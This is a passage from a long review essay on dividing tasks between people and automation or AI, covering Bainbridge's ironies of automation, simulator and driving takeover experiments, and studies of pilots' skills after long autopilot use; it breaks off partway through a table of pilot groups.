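# Dividing work between people and AI so that people can take back control

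## What it takes to resume work that a machine has been doing

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. Engineers and psychologists have argued over it since the 1950s, at first for air traffic control, later for cockpits, chemical plants and nuclear control rooms, and now for workplaces that hand tasks to AI. In many of these places, the machine normally does most of the work and a person stays on in case it fails. A takeover is the moment when that person resumes the task, whether as planned or because something has broken.

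In 1994 the first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, and accidentally activated the go-around mode. The autopilot broke off the landing, added thrust and trimmed the tail to raise the nose. The captain noticed the mode and called it out. Instead of switching it off, the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to lower the nose and continue the approach. The pilot was controlling the elevators while the autopilot controlled the thrust and the horizontal stabiliser, so they worked against each other. The first officer felt heavy resistance in the control column but did not know that the autopilot was causing it. The aircraft crashed, and people died. Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, attributes the crash to the first officer's poor understanding of how the automation behaved and to an autopilot that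 had no way to detect what the pilot wanted.

The takeover failed even though the pilot was trained, was already at the controls, and had a colleague naming the problem aloud. So anyone who gives part of a job to a machine has to consider more than who does the job better. They also have to work out what a person needs to take the job back, and whether the proposed division of work leaves that person with what they need.

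### From Fitts's list to scales of automation

The usual starting point is a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). Ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, wrote the report to advise the US Air Navigation Development Board on a future air traffic control system. According to the list, people had six advantages over the machines of the day: they could detect fainter lights and sounds, perceive patterns, improvise, store large amounts of knowledge for years and recall the relevant part, reason inductively, and exercise judgment. Machines had five advantages over people: they could respond quickly and apply great force smoothly, do repetitive work, hold information briefly and then erase it completely, reason deductively, and do many things at once.

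Used as a rule, the list leads to performance-based allocation, in which each task goes to whichever of person or machine now does it better or more cheaply, without counting effects on later skill. However, Fitts warned on the same page that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. He urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down, and suggested that machines monitor people instead. He argued that a controller who has to step in needs to know what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before, and that monitoring is one of the worst ways to keep anybody alert.

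Designers made more use of the list than of the warnings. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) describes a formal version of the comparison that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1983. The analyst places each function on a chart of expected human performance against expected machine performance. If one party would perform unacceptably, the other gets the function, and if both would, the designers should rethink it. If both are acceptable and one is clearly better, the better one normally gets it. Costs, workers' preferences and experience with proven designs decide only when the two are about equal. The chart does not account for how well a person would perform a function after years of not doing it.

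Other designers skip the comparison and automate whatever they can. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, calls this the predominant view in engineering and adds that many control engineers see the human as a disturbance to design out. Alphonse Chapanis, one of the ten psychologists behind the 1951 report, thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized". Allspaw (2013), in *A Mature Role for Automation*, quotes this line to explain the left-over principle, under which people get the functions that nobody could assign to a machine. He also quotes two later researchers, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who say the advice holds only if someone can guarantee that the automation will always work and will never suddenly need a person. The leftover work also gets harder. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, people doing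 software work once had a mixture of simple and complex tasks, but are left with more and more of the complex ones as machines take over the simple ones.

AI has since become good at some of the tasks on the human side of Fitts's list. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that modern systems in some cases rival or exceed people at tasks once considered uniquely human, and they doubt that the old two-column comparison has a future. If they are right, allocating tasks by performance gives the machine nearly all of them and leaves the person mainly as a backup. Talk of "better" AI tends to blur the difference between capability, which is how good the AI's output is when it works, and reliability, which is how often it works. The difference affects how much the backup matters,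 because greater capability strengthens the case for handing work over but doesn't help when the system is down.

People and machines usually share a task, and the degree of automation is how much of it the machine does, from gathering information through advising to deciding and acting. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In Cummings's wording, the computer offers no help at level 1, suggests a single course of action at level 4, and carries it out if the person approves at level 5. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied such levels to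 each stage of a task separately, so a system could gather information automatically but leave the decision to a person. They also cautioned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

The scales give designers a shared vocabulary, but researchers dispute whether they predict performance, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that they do for complex work. A level mainly specifies who may decide. A person with ten seconds to veto a plan is working at level 6 whether or not they can tell a good plan from a bad one.

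### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process gives its operator a job that only somebody already controlling the process could do. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing mostly about industrial plants.

A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

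Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the fine judgment of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. After a long period of watching, the same operator may overshoot and set the process swinging around its target. The operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections, and compensating for those corrections adds to the work. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they call for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, but the person taking over is unlikely to be either.

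Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. People learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone does not replace that experience. Bainbridge distinguished this long-term knowledge from the predictions and half-made decisions about the plant's present state that an operator keeps in mind from minute to minute. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm does not have that time and has to act on very little information.

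Bainbridge thought an operator could not monitor the machine effectively without help. Citing research on vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Because the designers installed the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which requires the human judgment that the designers thought inadequate.

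Automated plants may run well for years because the people monitoring them used to operate them manually, but the next generation of monitors will not have those skills. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice on the job.

Bainbridge's argument applies where the work has to go on and a person has some time, though not much, to take it over. She recognised exceptions. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator can help, so the designers must provide a reliable automatic response. If they can't, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where alarms are frequent, responding to them keeps operators in practice. Bainbridge argued that unused skill fades,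 but gave no figures for how fast it fades or how much harm this does. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to training, procedures and design, arguing that they treat variation in how people work as a liability although hardly any of these measures would succeed without it.

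### The conditions for a takeover

Bainbridge's steps combine several things that can fail separately. First, someone has to notice that a takeover is needed. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is beyond control. An AI system that writes text or code may give no warning, because its wrong answers can look like its right ones. The problem is made worse by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems the machine does not flag.

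Then the person needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At Nagoya the first officer clearly felt that something was wrong but misread what it was. People who have been watching a machine do a task take over less well than people who have been doing it themselves, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

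Taking over also requires skill. The direct way to measure it is to test unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the machine switched off. A good score does not show that a takeover would succeed, because the person being tested knows the machine is off and has had time to prepare. In a real failure, they may have a few seconds or several minutes, and drilled responses can sometimes give them more time.

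Resuming work also takes authority and staff, which are easier to forget. Johnson describes operators who answer for the outcome and are formally allowed to override the machine, but who end up following it because they lack the knowledge or time to override it. Fitts reported that automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed under overload in disasters when, in informed opinion, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. A telephone company can fall back on operators only if it still employs enough of them.

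Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It directly affects the skill condition. It also affects understanding, because the knowledge people use to interpret a situation fades too, and it uses up time, because people who are out of practice work more slowly. Loss of situation awareness affects noticing and understanding, and it can happen to a fully skilled person in an afternoon. The two losses need different remedies, because extra practice will not help much if nobody was watching the screen, and a better display is little use to a pilot who has forgotten how to land. Neither loss affects authority or staff, which depend on the organisation.

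Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which people learn it. Fitts described a similar problem in 1951. New display boards in air traffic centres blocked assistants' view of what the controller was doing, so they learned little on the job, and he expected that the aviation authorities might soon have to open special schools. Unlike a deskilled worker, someone who never learned has no skill to refresh and no earlier performance to compare with a test result. The loss shows up only in comparison with people who trained without the machine, and an employer may not notice it until the older staff retire.

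### Stopping, correcting and resuming

"Taking over" can mean stopping the machine, correcting its work or resuming the work without it. Suppose an AI agent has rewritten a company's billing software and the invoices come out wrong. To stop the agent, someone switches it off and goes back to last week's version. That requires someone to notice the problem, someone with the authority to act and an old version that still runs, but it may take no programming skill. To correct the software, someone must be able to read the code, recognise the error and fix it. To resume the work, the company needs enough programmers who can write the billing software without the agent, and enough time before the next invoices are due.

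An organisation can keep the ability to stop a machine long after losing the ability to do its work. Whether that is enough depends on the fallback, meaning whatever continues the work or brings it safely to a halt when the machine cannot be used. If a plant can shut down with little loss, stopping is a complete fallback. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so whoever stops the autopilot must immediately take over its job. At Nagoya, the first officer used force to try to correct an autopilot that needed to be stopped, and Johnson's account does not blame a lack of flying skill.

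### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have looked for these losses in several ways, each better at measuring some conditions than others. In a simulator, an experimenter can make the machine fail at a chosen moment and time the response, which works well for measuring noticing, understanding and speed. But a session lasts only hours, and skill may take months or years to fade. Other studies test the unaided skill of pilots and drivers after long real-world use of aids, but people who rely heavily on an aid may have differed from the others to begin with. Randomised trials avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the AI, then taking it away. Most of these trials are short, though, and their tasks are often simpler than a real job.

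Hospital studies follow clinicians as they care for real patients, usually without random assignment, so a change in caseload or staffing can be mistaken for a change in skill. Accident reports show how all the conditions acted together, in more detail than any experiment, but they cover failures and seldom the takeovers that went well. Surveys record what workers believe about their own skills, which may differ from what a test would find. Researchers use mathematical models to calculate what an employer should do if skill fades at a given rate, and how much the answer changes if that rate is wrong, but the models cannot establish that skill fades at all.

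## Simulator experiments on taking over from automation

Most takeover experiments follow the same plan. People learn a task on a simulator, then do it for a while with a machine handling part of it. The machine stops or goes wrong without warning, and they have to carry on by hand. The experimenters record how quickly people notice, how long they take to regain control and how well they perform afterwards. They vary the degree of automation between people, or between trials with the same people, to see whether recovery gets worse as the machine does more.

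Situation awareness is harder to score. In the usual method, which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and questions people about the situation. Real traffic can't be frozen, so for real vehicles de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, suggest asking questions while the task goes on, or tracking people's eyes.

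### Two early experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions by applying stored rules. When the expert system failed, students who had been relying on it were slower to decide for themselves, and this slowness was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that students had switched from working out answers to checking the machine's. Students who had kept more of the control lost less awareness. This gave designers a reason to aim for a medium degree of automation, high enough to help but low enough to keep the person involved. Manzey and colleagues, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as the common assumption but found the evidence for it mixed.

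A second experiment complicated the advice. Kaber and Endsley reported it in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), and Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) appears to be the fuller account. They split a task into monitoring, thinking up options, choosing one and carrying it out. They then assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels, from manual control to full automation.

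Thirty students did four ten-minute trials of a task that resembled a video game. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. The task rewarded students for clearing boxes and penalised them for each one that reached the deadline. They could not clear every box, so they had to plan. In two of the trials the automation failed three times, at random moments, for a minute each time. In the other two the experimenters froze the screen and asked questions. The sixty trials with failures were spread over ten levels, so each level had only about six.

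While the automation worked, students cleared the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. When the automation failed, students at level 3, who had been queuing up boxes for the computer in advance, took longer to regain control and cleared fewer boxes by hand. Students at level 8, where the computer did the choosing, also did badly. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were focused on the jobs ahead and overlooked what was happening in front of them. Students who still helped carry out the task recovered better.

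The awareness scores did not follow the 1995 pattern. Students understood the situation better at the levels where the computer made the choice or shared in it, including full automation, and Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the students being less busy. Level 8 was one of these levels, yet students there still recovered poorly when the automation failed, for some reason that the awareness questions did not detect.

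### Pooling eighteen experiments

Single experiments had given conflicting results, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 of them in 2014. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if the machine did more of the work at a given stage, or if it helped at a later stage, such as choosing an action rather than analysing information.

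Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings because few of the original papers had reported the effect sizes that an ordinary meta-analysis averages. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. They then averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

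| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after return to manual work | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance once it had stopped. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The benefit is better established than the harm. Five of the nine experiments on returning to manual work pointed towards harm, and the other four showed none. For situation awareness, five experiments showed a loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. The workload result just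 missed statistical significance.

A tau of −0.34 means that the order of results tends to reverse after a failure, but it doesn't measure how large the differences in results are. An employer weighing the harm from poor takeovers against the extra output would need those differences in seconds, errors or lost product.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for factors that made the trade-off better or worse. Participants' expertise, the number of tasks they had to do at once and the quality of the display made no visible difference, although there were too few experiments to rule any of these out. Whether the automation selected actions did seem to matter. In six experiments, some participants had automation that only gathered or analysed information, while others had automation that also selected actions. Across these six experiments, the average tau for the main task was +0.68 with the automation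 working and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, much as people remember words better if they produced them themselves.

The explanation is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found. But the table of results shows that only two of the six experiments measured return to manual work, so the −0.90 is the average of those two. Manzey and Onnasch helped run both.

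Onnasch and colleagues disagreed with the earlier advice on medium automation. They saw no safe middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when people had to take over. They recommended that people keep at least part of the work of deciding and acting where takeover matters. This is hard for an employer to do when its machine now makes better decisions than its staff.

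### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had only recently learned the task. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the results apply to professionals. They made this argument in reply to a 2018 review of the field by David Kaber, the researcher behind the ten-level experiment. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results, but he still found the levels useful, thought designers had nothing better, and wanted researchers to refine them.

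Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answer that 65 years of imprecise predictions suggest the concept is faulty, and that more detail won't fix it. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military staff work outside their expertise. The four experiments showed little sign of the trade-off. They also provided little evidence about takeover, because only one of them measured the return to manual work. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no effect.

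Jamieson and Skraaning also had evidence from practice. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration report, airlines wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots switch the parts of an autopilot on and off in combinations that do not fit an ordered series of levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker went through two of the best-known scales of automation and asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

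In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning report an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures. If the lumberjack effect had held, crews with more support should have had less awareness, a lighter workload and more trouble with failures.

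The defenders, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the automated aid itself breaks or gives wrong advice. In the simulator, a valve in the plant would fail to close, while the computer that guided the crew through the procedure kept working. A crew with a working aid might well handle a broken valve better the more the aid does.

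They also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators which readings were important, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They added that eight crews per condition may be too few to detect a difference, and that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. They also noted that the crews' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance scores did not show it.

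The objection about the valve seems to show that the experiment did not test takeover. The result still matters, because operators of real plants often face a fault in the plant while their computers are still running, and the experiment gives no reason to limit automation in that situation.

Other simulator studies from the same programme support the same conclusion, though they also have weaknesses. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examines four of them. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in to help when systems failed. Process experts searched the records and identified 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of what was happening, but Jamieson and Skraaning examined these and did not find the expected drop in performance. A 2002 experiment on a French simulator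 found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they were free to ignore the computer.

The remaining study showed how hard it is to measure levels of automation. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios from 1998 by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this order by counting and timing what the automatic devices did, and found that they could justify almost any order depending on what they counted.

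Expertise does not seem to protect people fully either. In a study of spacecraft docking, *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) concluded that automation can harm several aspects of how even highly experienced operators function. Wickens and colleagues add that the factors found in laboratory work often appear in aviation accident reports too. They consider it an open question whether the laboratory findings apply in real work settings, which is fair because so few experiments have switched off a professional's automation without warning.

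### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have run many more takeover experiments on driving. Some automated cars let drivers read or watch a film, provided they resume control when the car signals. Takeover time runs from that signal, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collects 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them done in simulators. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Much of that range comes from differences in what the experimenters asked drivers to do. In one study, drivers had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown and they took nearly 20 seconds.

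To find out what lengthens takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within each study, looked for correlations across studies, and then combined both in one statistical model. The three analyses agreed. Drivers took longer when the situation was less urgent, when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and when they had not yet done a takeover in that experiment. They also took longer when the car gave only a visual request, or none, than when it used sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

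Dense traffic can delay a takeover more than talking on the phone does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Talking on the phone raised those averages only to 2.76 and 3.66. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists these results along with others in which the drivers' age or the type of warning changed the average takeover time.

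A short takeover time does not mean that the driver understands the situation. Zhang and colleagues describe a takeover as a series of steps in which the driver perceives the request, makes sense of the situation, decides what to do, moves hands and feet into position and acts. These steps can overlap. Liang and colleagues note that some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the hands reach the wheel, and others up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way. The time to get the hands into position varies little between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. A driver can put their hands on the wheel before working out why the car issued the request.

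Understanding the situation takes longer because the driver has more information to recover. Martens and van den Beukel (2013) listed the road conditions, the surrounding traffic, the state of the vehicle and the route ahead. Even the stricter measure captures only the start of this process, since a driver can turn the wheel by two degrees without having checked the next lane.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers who had 3 seconds before the automation reached its limit took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers who had 7 seconds took 3.04. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with little time tend to take over quickly but poorly, because they overreact. Of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, one concluded that anything under 7 seconds is too short for a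 fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds is adequate. Both figures are far above the 2.72-second mean that a designer might otherwise use.

The mean is also misleading because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis used group averages, whereas collisions come from the slow outliers. The meta-analysis also measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well.

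Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as drivers get more time beyond what they need, but only up to a point. Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Instead of giving everyone a very long warning, Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the situation at hand and add a margin, though they say the idea still needs testing.

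Such a car would have to judge the driver's state, and recent studies have been working on how to do this. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers took over in nine simulated scenarios that combined three traffic densities with three activities other than driving. The researchers used the drivers' situation awareness and spare mental capacity to separately predict their reaction times, their own ratings of the takeover and objective measures of its quality. *When Context Dominates* (2026) covers signs of readiness to take over under different hazards and mental loads.

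Results from simulators may not match those from the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure from the experiments. The people at the wheel were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the gap may be due more to the drivers than to the simulators.

### Taking over from AI agents

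An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as changing a piece of software or moving data between applications. Someone who takes over from an agent halfway through is in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator, but few experiments published so far have measured how well people do this.

The nearest work relies on what users report. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants read about five types of agent failure, each with a short scenario. They described what they did, or would do, to recover and carry on working, and said how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again. Such answers can show which failures people run into and how they try to fix them, but not how long a recovery takes or how often people think the work is fixed when it isn't.

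*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests takeovers with AI agents in the role of the person. An agent makes a mistake in a long job that runs across several applications, and an agent has to take over the job at some later point. The researchers scored separately whether it noticed that something was wrong and how much of the job it completed. Extra training on examples of recovery helped agents notice errors more consistently than it helped them finish the job, and late takeovers remained difficult. By then the agent often had to go back to the application where the error began and work out the cause from what was left.

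An AI agent does not get bored or lose its skill while another agent works. If it still struggles to take over late, part of the difficulty comes from the state of the work rather than from human weakness. A person taking over would face that same difficulty as well as the out-of-the-loop problem.

### What a short session leaves out

The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment had no long-held skill to lose, and neither did the participants in most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. The harm that Onnasch and colleagues found after failures must therefore come mainly from things that change within a session, such as attention, habit and awareness. These experiments provide almost no evidence about workers who have let a machine do the job for five years.

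Failures are also more frequent in experiments than in real work. Kaber and Endsley's automation failed three times in ten minutes, whereas a person at work may wait years for the first serious failure. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster if they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so the laboratory figures may be too favourable. Some experimenters hand the task back to people at intervals to keep them involved, but within a session this mostly tests attention.

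De Winter and colleagues note several studies in which automated driving improved situation awareness, because drivers who had a reason to stay attentive could use the effort they saved on steering to watch the road. Knowing that an experimenter is watching gives people such a reason, but they can lose attention more easily on an uneventful commute.

Psychologists have studied how skills fade, though usually without automation. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues in which people learned to hold a model aircraft level and on target despite various disturbances. When they returned one to two years later, they did worse in the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of their practice. Other research that de Winter and colleagues cite suggests that people retain continuous control skills like this fairly well but forget step-by-step procedures more readily.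 If so, a pilot may still be able to handle the aircraft after forgetting what to do when an unfamiliar warning appears.

To show that automation itself causes this loss of skill, researchers would need to follow two groups for a long time, one that gave up the automation and one that kept using it. Few workers or employers would agree to that. De Winter and colleagues conclude that experimental evidence of deskilling from automation is scarce, and that what exists is correlational.

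## Skill tests of pilots and drivers after long use of aids

Long trials are hard to arrange, so researchers usually study long use by finding people who have already relied on an aid for years and testing them without it. They then check whether those who have recently practised the least, or used the aid for the most hours, do worst. Pilots and drivers suit this design because many have used such aids for most of their working lives, and researchers can test them safely in a simulator.

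The ideal test for deskilling would compare each person's score with their score from before they had the aid. Researchers almost never have that earlier score, and without it a poor result may only mean that the person was never good at the task. Instead, they compare people's scores with a substitute, such as a licensing standard that every pilot once met or the scores of a group that gets more practice.

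Researchers were studying how fast flying skills fade before cockpits were computerised. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they could fly well on instruments, stopped them flying and tested them again four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising when something was abnormal. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, see the influence of this work in today's rules. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone under visual flight rules, but can go only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments.

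### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Pilots who use automation might keep skills that pilots lose when they stop flying, because many airlines let them switch systems off for practice and all crews are supposed to check what the computers are doing. Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots had 17,844 flying hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer stores the planned route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs the aircraft from point to point.

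In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They flew the arrival once on autopilot. They flew all three phases by hand twice, once with a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and once with only the basic instruments. In another test, they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, without the flight management computer. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts pilots to such faults. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

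The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

| Skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying from basic instruments | Holding course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| | Holding speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| | Holding altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
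| | Following the descent path on approach | 2 of 16 |
| | Holding speed in the missed approach | 12 of 32 |
| Navigating by beacon | Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| | Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| | Identifying the point for a missed approach | 7 of 16 |
| | Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| | Flying the published heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 |
| Handling failed instruments | Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
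| | Holding heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| | Avoiding a near-stall with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying from basic instruments, but only two still practised it even sometimes. They flew by hand fairly well all the same. On the arrival, their errors did not differ significantly from those they made on autopilot. They had real trouble only with speed in the missed approach, a busy phase, where they made 12 errors in 32 attempts from basic instruments and 2 in 32 with the flight director. (The paper's text gives these two conditions the other way round from its table.)

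None of the pilots practised navigating by beacon, and only one completed the navigation test without an error. Fifteen could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. The pilots made mistakes in consulting the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

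When instruments failed, almost every pilot said that something was wrong, but many did not follow this up. Five pilots with a faulty altimeter never checked the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stick shaker, which shakes the controls to warn of a stall, and eight set it off four times or more. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. The seven pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

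The researchers conclude that pilots keep their hand-flying and scanning skills reasonably well, while navigation and diagnosis suffer. The error counts support this only moderately. In total, pilots made 34 errors in 336 hand-flying tasks from basic instruments (10%) and 27 in 160 navigation tasks (17%). The conclusion depends more on how serious the errors were. The few pilots who drifted off the approach path while flying by hand noticed quickly and broke off the landing, whereas missed descents left pilots more than 4,000 feet from the right altitude on average. The results on diagnosing failures are harder to interpret, because nobody had tested these pilots on false airspeed readings at the start of their careers, and newly trained pilots might have struggled too.

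### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight in general or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director and 7% when flying from basic instruments. They also reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when they had the flight management computer and 5% when they did not.

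Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often when the airspeed readings were false (0.76). Unrelated thoughts had no significant correlation with how well they flew by hand. Casner and colleagues infer that automation gives pilots spare attention, and that how pilots use it determines which skills they keep. For example, pilots still practise navigation mentally if they follow what the computer is doing instead of thinking about something else. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, although designers had meant automation to give them more time to plan ahead.

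Because the researchers recorded thoughts and errors on the same day, the results may have another explanation. A pilot whose mind drifts easily might miss a turn in the simulator through inattention, without having lost any skill over the years. However, pilots reported few unrelated thoughts while navigating without the computer, which is when they made the navigation errors, and this counts against inattention as the cause. With only 16 pilots, the measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

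### Pilots with many landings and pilots with few

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, measured how precisely pilots fly by hand and examined whether this depends on recent practice. They tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random. Random selection matters because pilots who doubt their own flying are less likely to volunteer for a test of it. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) describe the four groups of pilots in *Stirring the Pot*, a further analysis of the same flights.

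| Group | Pilots | Average age | Total flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings flown in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
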